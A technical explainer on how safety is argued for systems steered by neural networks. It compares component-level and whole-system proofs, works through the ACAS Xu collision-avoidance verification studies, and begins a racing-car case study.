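# Component-level and whole-system safety arguments for systems controlled by neural networks

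## Two ways to argue that the system is safe

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples. Engineers now use neural networks to steer cars and drones and to recognise what is in camera images. Before a machine that uses one carries passengers or shares a road, its maker has to persuade someone, usually a regulator, that it is safe enough. The maker can do this in two ways. One is to state a requirement for the network by itself, show that the network meets it, and show that the machine stays safe with any network that meets it. The other is to examine the network, the machine and its surroundings only as they run together, without setting a separate requirement for the network.

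### The control loop and the assurance case

A controlled machine works in a loop. Sensors measure the state of the machine and its surroundings, a controller turns the measurements into a command, and actuators such as brakes or a steering motor carry it out. The machine moves, and the sensors measure again. Control engineers call the physical system being controlled, such as a car, aircraft or robot, the *plant*, and they describe it with equations of motion. The *closed loop* is the network, plant, sensors and surroundings operating together, with each output changing the next input. Because of this feedback, a small error also affects later inputs. If a network steers a car slightly too far left, its next input is a view of the road that a better network would never have received.

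The network can be the controller, taking in a few numbers such as position and speed and returning a steering command. It can instead handle perception, taking in a picture and returning an estimate, such as the car's distance from the lane centre or the colour of a traffic light, which ordinary software uses to work out the command. A controller may have two inputs, while a colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million, each with 256 possible values. The number of possible pictures is therefore 256 to the power of 1.8 million, a figure that Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, give to show why checking everything at once is hopeless. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, note that there is also no established way to describe mathematically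 which pictures a real camera might deliver.

A *network specification* is a requirement stated only over the network's own inputs and outputs. A typical one has the form "for every input in this set, the output stays out of that set". A *system-level property*, such as "no collision", is a requirement on the closed loop. Specialised solvers can prove many network specifications, but using such a proof to show that the system avoids collisions also requires working out how the plant responds to the network's outputs.

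An *assurance case* is the document that presents the reasoning to a regulator, and it is called a safety case when its claim is about safety. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body, defines it in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) as "a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment. An international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), is stricter and requires the argument to be sound, meaning that its premises are all true and its conclusion follows from them. It also lists sources of doubt: the inference may not hold, the stated context may be wrong, or the evidence may be irrelevant or untrustworthy. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts assurance cases for insulin pumps and the Federal Aviation Administration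 accepts them for aviation systems, according to *Assurance Case Patterns for Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Neural Networks* (Kaur, Ivanov and colleagues, 2020).

### The two arguments as rules

Kaur and colleagues started from the software tools that could supply evidence. Some of these tools analyse a network separately, and others analyse the closed loop with the network inside it. The researchers drew up a modular assurance-case pattern for the first kind and a holistic one for the second. They wrote that earlier patterns for machine learning had argued only about the learned component and gave no assurance about the entire system.

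N is the network, M is a mathematical model or simulator of everything else in the loop, M(N) is the two running together, and P is a specification for the network. In each rule below, if someone shows that the lines above the bar hold, the line under it follows.

```
COMPONENT-LEVEL (modular) ARGUMENT

  N satisfies P
  for every network f: if f satisfies P, then M(f) is safe
  ---------------------------------------------------------
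  M(N) is safe


HOLISTIC ARGUMENT

  an analysis of M(N) as a whole finds its runs safe
  ---------------------------------------------------------
  M(N) is safe


FROM THE MODEL TO THE REAL SYSTEM (both arguments)

  M(N) is safe
  M matches the real plant, sensors and surroundings
  closely enough
  ---------------------------------------------------------
  the real system with N is safe
```

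The component-level rule lets different people work with different tools. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write the same rule as a single formula. They use a network solver to show that N satisfies P, and an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks human-guided proofs, for the statement about every network f. Because that statement doesn't mention N, engineers who retrain the network have to check the new one against P but don't have to redo the analysis of the car or aircraft.

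This is *assume-guarantee reasoning*, which is older than its use on neural networks. It involves proving the rest of the system safe on an assumption about one component, then showing that the component satisfies the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues illustrate it with a car that has to stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. They require the brakes and the vehicle to bring the speed to zero within three seconds whenever the network outputs red. The network must in turn output red whenever the picture shows a red light, but no formula specifies which pictures do, so they instead use small regions around training pictures whose correct label is known. A solver checks that every picture in a region gets the same label as the picture at its centre. The proof covers only those regions, so the car also needs a run-time monitor, a check during operation that triggers a fallback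 when a picture falls outside them.

The premise of the holistic rule is nearly the same as its conclusion, so all the work is in the analysis. Where the aim is a proof, the usual method is *reachability analysis*, which computes a set containing every state the closed loop can enter from given starting states and checks that no unsafe state is in it. The simplest version unrolls the loop, passing a whole set of states through the network, then through the equations of motion, then through the network again. Daggitt and colleagues object that such guarantees usually cover only a bounded stretch of time, and that the tools slow down badly as the system or the time span grows. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues describe a way to remove the time limit by dividing the state space into finitely many cells and recording which cells can lead to which. The conclusion then holds for runs of any length,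 but approximation error builds up with every step. A controller that updates more often normally controls better, but existing methods can prove it safe only over a smaller region.

Both arguments apply to the real system only if the premise about M in the last rule holds. This premise, the *model-validity claim*, is that the model or simulator used as evidence matches the real system closely enough. Kaur and colleagues split it into a claim about the dynamics model, which predicts how the plant moves, and a claim about the observation model, which predicts what the sensors would report in each state. They consider observation models hard to validate in general because real surroundings are complex and uncertain. They tried the holistic pattern on a small racing car and the modular pattern on a car with emergency braking, but said that both were illustrations and should not convince anyone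 that the systems were safe.

We can make "closely enough" precise by requiring M to allow every run that the real system can produce, though it may allow others too. Any safety property that holds in all runs of M then holds in the real system. Engineers try to meet this requirement by adding disturbances and sensor error to the model. Each addition makes the model-validity claim easier to believe but makes it harder to prove that M(N) is safe.

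### One example worked by hand

Let the state of the system be a single number x, for instance a vehicle's distance from the lane centre, scaled so that the lane ends at 1 on one side and −1 on the other. At each step the network adds a correction:

next x = x + N(x)

The system is safe if |x| never exceeds 1, whatever the starting point between −1 and 1.

Suppose the network specification requires N(x) to stay within 0.1 of −0.5x for every x between −1 and 1. Any network that meets it gives a next state of 0.5x plus an error of at most 0.1, so the size of the next state is at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. That is inside the range where the specification applies, so the same reasoning covers every later step. The component-level argument therefore succeeds regardless of how many neurons the network has or how it was trained.

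Now suppose that training produced N(x) = −0.9x. At x = 1 the specification allows an output between −0.6 and −0.4, so this network fails the check with an output of −0.9. Yet the next state is 0.1x, which brings the vehicle back to the centre faster than the specification requires. The specification is sufficient for safety but not necessary. Among networks of the form N(x) = −kx, the loop is safe for every k from 0 to 2, but the specification allows only those from 0.4 to 0.6, a tenth of the range. A failed component check therefore does not by itself show whether a network is safe or dangerous.

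The remedy is a weaker specification, and the weakest that works here is |x + N(x)| ≤ 1 for every x between −1 and 1, which −0.9x satisfies. But this is the system-level property rewritten as a condition on N, and writing it requires the plant's equation. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) derive such conditions automatically in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They analyse the system without its perception network and compute the weakest assumption on the network's outputs that guarantees safety.

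An engineer who had not looked at the plant might have chosen a simpler specification, such as "always push towards zero". The network N(x) = −3x satisfies it at every x other than zero, and a solver would confirm this. But the next state is x − 3x = −2x, so a vehicle that starts at 0.1 goes to −0.2, then 0.4, −0.8 and 1.6, doubling its distance from the centre at every step until it has left the lane. The premise that every network which pushes towards zero keeps the loop safe is false, because the specification sets no limit on how hard the network may push.

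A holistic analysis needs none of these specifications. With N(x) = −0.9x, the set of states from −1 to 1 shrinks in one step to the set from −0.1 to 0.1, which lies inside the original set, so the system is safe forever. With N(x) = −3x, the same calculation shows that the state can leave the original set. A real network has no such simple formula, so tools compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. For example, a crude tool might compute the ranges of x (−1 to 1) and −0.9x (−0.9 to 0.9) separately and add them. The result, −1.9 to 1.9, raises a false alarm because the calculation ignores the fact that both terms depend on the same x. A holistic proof can therefore also fail on a good network, because the tool is too imprecise.

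Both arguments show that the network N(x) = −0.5x is safe in the model. A real vehicle steered by this network could still leave the lane if a steady crosswind, which the model leaves out, added 0.6 to its position at every step. Starting from the centre, the vehicle would move to 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05, which is outside the lane, even though every proof about the model was correct.

### Deriving a specification from the plant

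Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, treat a car whose model does include wind and sensor error, adapting a problem that Boyer, Green and Moore set in 1990. The road is 6 units wide. The speed of the crosswind changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. The network receives the current sensor reading s and the previous reading r, and it returns a change in the car's sideways velocity. The network specification is that, whenever both readings are within 3.25 of the centre line,

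|N(s, r) + 2s − r| < 1.25

Nobody would guess this from watching people drive, but it falls out of the equations of motion. In each step the car moves sideways by its velocity plus the wind. Its latest move therefore already contains the sum of the two, and the next position is

next position = 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + N(s, r) + (change in wind)

The network receives readings instead of true positions, which introduces an error of at most 2 × 0.25 for the current position and 0.25 for the previous one, or 0.75 in total. The wind can add up to 1, so the next position is less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 from the centre, which is exactly half the width of the road. The next reading is then within 3.25, so the specification applies again. A car that starts at rest on the centre line in still air therefore stays on the road for ever. The figure of 1.25 is the half-width of 3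 minus 1 for the wind and 0.75 for sensor error.

Daggitt and colleagues prove the property by induction in Agda, a theorem prover. In the 2026 paper, they say that the automatic closed-loop tools would not help to prove this result, because it has no time limit. They also apply the method to a medical device described by differential equations. The model-validity claim is unusually easy to see in the car example, because most of it consists of two numbers. If the wind changes by 2 in one step, the theorem no longer applies.

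Even in so small a system, the component-level argument depends on a unit conversion that the rule does not show. Software rescales each reading in metres from the range −4 to 4 to the range 0 to 1 before passing it to the network. The solver works on the rescaled numbers, while the proof about the car uses the original units. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical method for linking the two. Engineers commonly write the specification three times, for training, the solver and the theorem prover, and rely on an informal judgement that all three versions mean the same thing. The Vehicle language generates the three versions from one text, which removes a source of error, but the theorem prover still has to accept the solver's result without checking it.

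A mismatch can also arise when the network receives information about more objects than the model contains. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), the proved model contains two cars, but the network takes in the states of up to three more. The check on the network therefore assumes, for the single-lane case, that each of these further cars is faster than the car behind it. The proof is still valid, but the assumption becomes part of the operating conditions, the stated range of places, speeds, weather and traffic to which any safety claim is limited. Someone then has to find out how often real traffic violates the assumption.

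### Kinds of evidence

The rules fix what somebody has to show and leave open how. Each of the four common kinds of evidence can serve either argument.

| Evidence | Applied to a network specification | Applied to the closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A solver shows that no input in the stated set gives a forbidden output | A computed set of reachable states contains no unsafe state |
| Falsification | A guided search looks for an input that breaks the specification | A guided search looks for a run that ends in a collision |
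| Statistical testing | Testers sample inputs with known right answers and estimate an error rate | Testers sample runs, simulated or real, and estimate a failure rate |
| Operating record | Engineers compare logged outputs with what turned out to be the case | Engineers count incidents over hours or miles of service |

Falsification finds real faults, but a search that finds none does not prove the system safe. Kaur and colleagues accept the absence of counterexamples as evidence, partly because they had no better option. As of 2020, system-level proof had worked only for networks used as controllers, because the inputs of perception networks have too many dimensions. Researchers have since found a way to include cameras in such proofs. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues explain that the camera is replaced with a second network that generates a picture from the vehicle's position and heading,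 so the combined network has only a few inputs. The proof then covers generated pictures, so the model-validity claim must include how closely they resemble real ones.

An operating record comes from the real system, so the evidence doesn't depend on a simulator. The model-validity claim becomes a claim that future conditions and future versions of the software will resemble those behind the record, and that claim needs support. ISO/IEC/IEEE treat service experience as useful evidence and want the assurance case revised as new experience comes in.

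Statistical evidence fits the component-level rule less easily than proof does. Păsăreanu and colleagues allow testing in place of proof for individual components but warn that it gives only empirical guarantees. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the network outputs −0.5x everywhere except between 0.40 and 0.41, where it wrongly outputs +1. A tester who samples states evenly between −1 and 1 will measure an error rate of 0.5%. In the closed loop, a vehicle that starts between 0.40 and 0.41 leaves the lane at once. One that starts between 0.80 and 0.82 leaves it a step later, because the network's correct output moves it into the faulty interval. Altogether, 1.5% of starting points end in failure, three times the measured error rate. If the faulty output had been −0.9x instead, the network would have broken the specification just as often, but no vehicle would have left the lane. A component-level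 argument that uses an error rate therefore needs a different statement about the plant, one that covers networks that occasionally break P and accounts for where they break it.

Most real assurance cases will mix these kinds of evidence, with a proof for one component, tests for another and a service record for a third. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of a 2024 research workshop, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) say that how to combine such results coherently is still an open question. They ask whether the results deserve different degrees of confidence, whether anyone can compute an overall figure, and whether techniques applied to different parts of a system even verify the same property.

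## Aircraft collision avoidance: proven network properties and remaining collisions

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots when another aircraft comes too close and tells them to climb or descend. Its next generation, ACAS X, includes a variant for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, which advises turns to the left or right. The designers of ACAS Xu computed the advice beforehand by treating an encounter between two aircraft as a decision problem under uncertainty, with a large penalty for a collision and a small one for an unnecessary alert. They stored the results in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and engineers worried that certified aircraft hardware would not have the memory for it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) recounts that researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table. An early prototype has 45 small networks that together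 need less than 3 megabytes.

The aircraft carrying the system is the *ownship*, and the other is the *intruder*. The prototype uses seven quantities: the distance between the aircraft, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's direction of flight, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The last two only select the network. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories. The selected network takes the other five quantities and returns a score for each of five advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The advisories are clear-of-conflict (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The system makes a new decision every second, so a one-minute encounter involves sixty decisions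 and often several networks.

The system-level property is that the ownship never has a *near mid-air collision*, which means coming within 500 feet horizontally of the intruder at the same altitude. Most of the proofs about the prototype instead concern single decisions by single networks.

### What a solver proved about single decisions

Katz and colleagues wrote ten network specifications for the prototype and checked them with Reluplex, a solver they had built for the purpose. The best known, Property 3, requires that the network not advise clear-of-conflict when the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship. It applies when the intruder is 1500 to 1800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, the two headings are opposed to within about 2.4 degrees, the ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 960 or more.

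To prove such a property, the solver searches for a violation, here an input in the stated range for which clear-of-conflict has the lowest score. If it can show that no such input exists, the property holds. The search is difficult because the network's nodes are ReLUs. Each one adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. If we knew which nodes were outputting zero, the network would be a linear formula, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, could check the property. But each of these networks has 300 such nodes, so there are 2^300 combinations to try. Katz and colleagues also prove that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

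Reluplex avoids most of the combinations by delaying the choice. It represents each node by two variables, one for the sum going in and one for the output, and temporarily allows their values to be inconsistent. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two hidden nodes and returns its input unchanged for inputs between 0 and 1. They ask whether an input in that range can give an output of at least 0.5. The solver starts with every variable at 0 and proceeds as follows.

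1. The output has to be at least 0.5, so the solver raises it to 0.5. The first hidden node must then pass on 0.5.
2. The sum going into that node is still 0, which contradicts the ReLU rule, so the solver raises it to 0.5 as well.
3. The network's input must now be 0.5, and the sum going into the second node becomes −0.5. A ReLU turns −0.5 into 0, which is the value that node already has.

Everything now agrees, and the solver has found an example without considering any node's two cases separately. On the aircraft networks, the solver split a node into its two cases only after repairing it five times, and it often needed to split only about a tenth of the nodes. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, the kind most often used for images.

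Property 3 held on all 42 networks to which it applied, and the proofs took just under eight hours in total. Property 1 limits the score of clear-of-conflict when the intruder is distant and much slower. The solver proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on four. Property 8 requires the network to advise either weak left or clear-of-conflict when the aircraft are well separated in height and the previous advisory was weak left, but the solver found an input on which the network did neither. The network also disagreed with the lookup table on that input, so Katz and colleagues planned to retrain it. They also caution that the solver uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so its results are not fully guaranteed.

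Property 2 requires that clear-of-conflict never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers judged the networks acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so after a turn advisory they may rank clear-of-conflict last even when the intruder is far off. The network N(x) = −0.9x in the worked example likewise broke its specification but was safe.

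Researchers still use these properties to compare solvers, and can lose sight of what the properties mean for aircraft. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) presents a way to bound the probability that a network violates a property. It describes property 2 as requiring the network not to choose clear-of-conflict. Clear-of-conflict is the sensible advice for a distant and much slower intruder, so over the original inputs a network would violate this version by giving the right advice. This matters little for measuring a solver's speed, but it would matter a lot in an assurance case.

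### Why these proofs do not exclude a collision

Reluplex provides evidence only for the first premise of the component-level rule, that the network satisfies its specification. Supporting the second premise requires equations for how aircraft move. To fill this gap, Katz and colleagues suggested combining their solver with an earlier analysis by Jeannin and colleagues, who had identified the regions in which collisions cannot occur under a lookup-table version of ACAS X.

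Proving property 3 does not prevent any near mid-air collisions between aircraft at the same height. In every state the property covers, the two aircraft are at most 1800 feet apart and closing at about 1940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time the strongest turn moves the ownship about 22 feet sideways. The aircraft are so nearly aligned that, if they are at the same height, they will pass within 200 feet of each other whatever the network advises, so a near mid-air collision is already certain. The property is still a reasonable check that the network has learned something sensible.

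Choosing states further away would help, but "not clear-of-conflict" would still permit a turn in either direction, including towards the intruder. A different decision a second later, perhaps from a different network, can also undo a good one. Ruling out collisions therefore requires analysing the whole sequence of decisions together with the movement they cause.

### Two forward analyses at fixed speeds

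Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, did this for HorizontalCAS, a simpler relative of the prototype with fewer networks, half as many neurons per layer, and a range of 50,000 feet. They fixed the ownship's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185. They divided the possible encounters into cells, computed which advisories the network could give anywhere in each cell, and then used the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could be in next. At the start, 80 seconds before the aircraft lose vertical separation, every cell counts as possible. As the calculation moves forward, the network's advice makes the cells in a region around the ownship unreachable.

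Julian and Kochenderfer proved that the aircraft stay at least 1046 feet apart, more than twice the required distance, if both aircraft follow the equations of motion exactly. When they allowed slight deviations, the computed set reached a near mid-air collision. They could not prove safety at equal speeds either, because over-approximation errors let the modeled intruder get closer than a real one could. To address these problems, they changed the network's training table by lowering the penalty for alerts. The resulting network kept the aircraft further apart, but it alerted in more situations.

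Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, point out that the HorizontalCAS analysis checks only separate instants, so it could miss a collision that happens between them. Their method covers the time in between. It starts from a small box of possible states and computes a larger box that contains every position the aircraft can take during the next second. It then bounds the network's outputs to find which advisories are possible, and follows each separately.

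They applied this to five of the 45 networks, those for aircraft at the same height, with the ownship at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600. An encounter begins when the intruder comes within sensor range, which they set at 8000 feet. They divided the circle at that range into 629 arcs and the intruder's possible headings into 316 intervals, giving 198,764 starting cells. When a proof failed, the program split the cell into eight and tried again, up to twice. After about 12 days, it had proved safety for 90.3% of the possible starting states.

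The other 9.7% are unproved but do not necessarily lead to a collision. Some of them must be unsafe, though, whatever network is used. Two aircraft flying exactly head-on at these speeds close 8000 feet in just over six seconds. In this model an advisory takes effect a second after the measurement, so the ownship can turn for little more than five seconds, and even the strongest turn moves it less than 500 feet to the side by the time the aircraft draw level. The proofs were hardest, however, for intruders approaching from the left or right, where the proved share fell to about 75%. Clavière and colleagues suggest a run-time monitor that would use the map of unproved cells and switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter starts in one of them.

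### Searching backwards from the collision

Both analyses kept the speeds fixed, because each additional variable multiplies the number of cells. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) let both speeds vary over the full range for which the networks were trained, from 100 to 1200 feet per second for the ownship and from 0 to 1200 for the intruder. They used *backward reachability*, which starts from a collision and works back in time, so they only had to consider states that lead to a collision, and there may be few of those.

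In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, the unsafe states are those with |x| above 1. If N(x) = −3x, the next state is −2x, so the state one step before an unsafe state must have |x| above 0.5. Some of those states are permitted starting states, so the search ends at once with a counterexample. If N(x) = −0.9x, the next state is 0.1x, and the earlier state would need |x| above 10. No run can start there, so the system is safe.

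For the aircraft, the search goes like this.

1. Divide all collision states into small pieces. Because only relative position matters, Bak and Tran put the intruder at the origin, flying due east. In the coarsest version the pieces are 500 feet wide, 100 feet per second deep in each speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. Each piece also has a previous advisory and a choice between aircraft that stay at the same height and aircraft whose heights are converging. This makes 1,267,200 pieces.
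2. Take one piece and compute where both aircraft were a second earlier. The piece fixes which advisory the ownship was following, and under a fixed advisory the equations are linear, so they can run backwards without any error.
3. Check which of these earlier states are consistent with the network. Round them to points on a grid, run the network on each point, and keep only those where it gives the advisory assumed in step 2. Which network was in use depends on the advisory before that, so try all five.
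4. If a remaining state has the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart (ten nautical miles, the limit of the system's range), an ordinary encounter can end in this collision. If not, go back another second from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter can reach this piece.

The rounding in step 3 makes the search practical. Tools that analyse a network over a whole region have to bound its output, and the bounds are loose. *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and colleagues, 2022) uses such bounds to search backwards. The error they introduce builds up from step to step and makes the computed sets too large, so the paper reduces it by dividing up both the target and the set of earlier states. Bak and Tran need no bounds because they only run the network on a finite list of inputs. Graphics processors do this quickly,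 and the method works for networks of any size or type. However, it works only when the number of inputs is small, which rules out camera images.

However, the search analyses a system that rounds its measurements before passing them to the network, so a collision it finds might not occur in the original system. For each collision found, Bak and Tran therefore run a simulation from one of its starting points, using the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft miss each other, they halve one of the grid spacings and search again. They prove that this procedure eventually either finds a collision in the original system or shows that the rounded system is safe.

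### The collisions it found

Bak and Tran tried to prove the prototype safe. Instead, they found collisions in the rounded system with the coarsest grid, usually in less than a minute, and these collisions also occurred in the original system.

The most troubling case is a tail chase. The ownship is flying at 114 feet per second (about 125 km/h), and the intruder, 61,462 feet away, is coming up from behind at 1100 feet per second. Bak and Tran's published starting values imply that the intruder would have passed about 4250 feet away, on the right, if both aircraft had flown straight ahead. For the first seven seconds the system advises clear-of-conflict. Then, with the intruder still 54,500 feet away, it advises a weak right turn. It keeps advising right turns for almost a minute, until the ownship has turned through nearly 90 degrees. The aircraft come within 254 feet of each other, in a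 collision that would not have happened without the system.

In another case, the system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, and the intruder hits the slow ownship 56 seconds later. In a third, the intruder flies slowly, at 390 feet per second, and the encounter lasts 159 seconds. Shortly before the end, the advice jumps from weak left to strong right. At that moment the intruder is directly behind the ownship, and the angle that describes its direction flips from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values mean the same direction, but the network receives the largest possible change in that input. Bak and Tran think that this jump probably caused the collision.

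Since many of the failures had a slow ownship and a fast intruder, they next tried narrower operating conditions. For ownship speeds between 1000 and 1200 feet per second, they obtained a complete proof for the rounded system after checking 3.7 million pieces in about 32 minutes. For speeds between 950 and 1000, they again found a collision in the original system, with the ownship at 964 feet per second. The aircraft come within 498.5 feet of each other, just inside the 500-foot limit, but this still rules out a safety proof of the original system for any range that includes that case. The proved range has little practical use because 1000 feet per second is about 1100 km/h, faster than an airliner cruises, and few unmanned aircraft fly that fast.

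Random simulation rarely produced collisions. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the same number as an earlier evaluation of the compressed system, and repeated each batch a hundred times. With the aircraft at the same height, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. With converging heights, the average was 0.07, and most batches contained none. The random collisions clustered at extreme speeds, averaging 998 feet per second for the intruder and 133 for the ownship. In 150 million same-height encounters, no collision involved an intruder slower than 928 feet per second, but the backward search had found one with an intruder at 390. With converging heights, the fastest ownship in any random collision flew at 343 feet per second, while the search had found a collision with an ownship at 964.

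Bak and Tran drew the speeds and angles evenly from the whole permitted range, so these averages are not collision rates for real airspace. The earlier evaluation used a model of real manoeuvres, included sensor noise, and put the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 1 in 10,000, but it could not show whether the noise or the system was the cause. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, which rules out noise as the cause of the collisions they found. They also object to the usual practice of scoring such systems by comparing the number of collisions with and without the system over many simulations, because a system can score well and still cause some collisions itself, as in the tail chase.

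The three closed-loop studies compare as follows.

| | Julian and Kochenderfer | Clavière and colleagues | Bak and Tran |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | HorizontalCAS, smaller and fewer networks | The prototype's five networks for equal height | All 45 networks of the prototype |
| Direction of search | Forwards | Forwards | Backwards from collisions |
| Ownship and intruder speed (feet per second) | 200 and 185 | 700 and 600 | 100 to 1200 and 0 to 1200 |
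| Collisions checked | At separate instants | Continuously | Once a second |
| Pieces and computing time | 74 million cells, 227 CPU hours | 198,764 starting cells, about 12 days | 3.7 million pieces, about 32 minutes (for the proof) |
| Result | Safe under exact equations of motion | 90.3% of starting states proved safe | Collisions in the original networks; rounded system safe at ownship speeds of 1000 to 1200 |

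The computing times are not directly comparable because the systems, speeds and machines differ. Bak and Tran ran one closer comparison, in which they gave their larger networks the fixed speeds of the HorizontalCAS study. They proved the rounded system safe in 60.6 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors, which is at most a little over two processor hours. Most of the 227 hours in the earlier study went into analysing the networks, the step that rounding replaces.

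### What the assumptions do to each result

Bak and Tran assume perfect sensors, an ownship that follows every advisory exactly and immediately, constant speeds, and an intruder that flies straight. A collision under these ideal conditions is strong evidence against the networks, because there is no reason to expect better results with real sensors and delays. The same assumptions weaken the proof at 1000 to 1200 feet per second, which does not cover encounters where the intruder turns. Julian and Kochenderfer's method can include sensor error, inexact turns and pilot delay, but their proof failed once they relaxed the equations of motion even slightly.

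The analysis checks for collisions only once a second, so the proof can miss collisions that happen between checks, although any counterexample found is still real. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2400 feet per second cross the 1000-foot width of the danger zone in less than half a second, so they can enter and leave it between two checks. The proof covers starting points at all distances just outside the range, so when a collision is missed, a very similar one that starts at a slightly different distance will often be detected, but not always. Bak and Tran say that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets to cover the movement between checks.

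The proof also applies only to the version with rounded inputs. One way to deal with this is to round the inputs on the aircraft too, so that the same software is analysed and flown. Bak and Tran suggest that this could appeal to certifiers, since a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table, and the advice would normally get only slightly worse.

These results all concern an early prototype. *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025) cites a standard for ACAS Xu that EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics, issued in 2020. The collisions found in the 45 networks are not direct evidence about a system built to that standard.

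### Network, table or operating range

A counterexample shows that the system fails, but not which part to repair. The networks may approximate the table poorly, the table may contain bad advice, or the operating conditions may include encounters in which a collision is unavoidable.

Bak and Tran tend to blame the operating conditions for the collision in which the ownship turned as soon as the intruder came into range. They say that it might be prevented by a longer range, which would probably mean retraining the networks, or by an additional advisory that forbids turning. But from their starting values, the ownship could have avoided the collision within the existing range. At 140 feet per second, a continuous strong left turn follows a circle about 5400 feet across, and the intruder's straight path never comes within 4000 feet of that circle. The ownship had nearly a minute, but the system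 chose weak right instead of strong left. So the advice was at fault in this case too, as it plainly was in the tail chase. The operating conditions better explain the head-on encounters of Clavière and colleagues, where 8000 feet leaves too little time for any turn.

It is harder to tell whether the bad advice comes from the networks or from the table. The failure of property 8 proves that at least one network departs from the table. The jump at 180 degrees suggests a problem with the way the networks receive their inputs, and HorizontalCAS avoids such a jump in the intruder's position by using x and y coordinates. But the table was never meant to prevent every collision. It minimises an expected cost, so its designers accepted some risk in rare encounters in return for fewer alerts, and a perfect copy would carry the same risk. Julian and Kochenderfer got better separation by changing the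 costs used to generate the table.

Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, so their results do not show whether the collisions come from the table or from its compression into networks. Running the table on the starting states they published would test this. If the table avoids a collision, the compression caused it. Retraining the networks to copy the table more closely will not help with collisions that the table also fails to avoid.

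### The table as the specification

Clavière and colleagues argue at the system level because most networks lack a complete specification. The ACAS Xu networks are unusual because they are meant to reproduce a table, which could serve as their specification. It would cover every situation in the operating range, unlike the ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote by hand.

The table has entries only at grid points, so the specification needs a rule for the space between them. A natural rule is that, anywhere inside a cell of the table, the network must choose an advisory that the table gives at one of the cell's corners. A solver can check this cell by cell, and some cells will fail. The aircraft could carry the original table entries for those cells as a fallback, with a run-time monitor that checks whether the current situation lies in one of them. If 1% of the cells failed, the fallback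 would need about 20 megabytes, in addition to the 3 megabytes for the networks and the space for a list of the failed cells, and the total would still be about a hundredth of the size of the full table.

Rounding would make the check even simpler. If the software rounds every measurement to the nearest grid point of the table, the network receives only those points as inputs, so engineers can run it once on each and compare its output with the table's, without a solver. Wherever the outputs agree, the network and the table with rounded inputs are the same controller. Without rounding, a network could match some corner in every cell and still choose a different sequence of turns from the table, which over sixty decisions could take the aircraft somewhere the table would not have. The second premise of the component-level rule would then still need a proof about the closed loop.

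*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) examines safety nets as a way to certify compressed tables of this kind. Its test cases are HCAS and VCAS, two open-source compressions inspired by early ACAS X prototypes, which give horizontal and vertical advice respectively. The hazard it describes is an incorrect advisory that sends the aircraft towards the intruder, as happened in the tail chase. Using a table as the specification guards against that hazard only where the table's advice is right. If the table turns the ownship into the intruder's path, a network that does the same will pass every check.

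## A racing car verified as a whole

The ACAS Xu networks copy a table, so engineers can compare the two. Most networks that steer vehicles have no such reference. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained networks to steer an F1/10 car, a one-tenth-scale racing car, through a hallway using only laser scanner readings. Nobody can say in advance which steering angle is right for every possible scan, so there was no obvious specification to check the networks against. The researchers therefore used the holistic argument, which only required them to specify how the car moves, what the scanner reports, where the car starts and how far it must stay from the walls.

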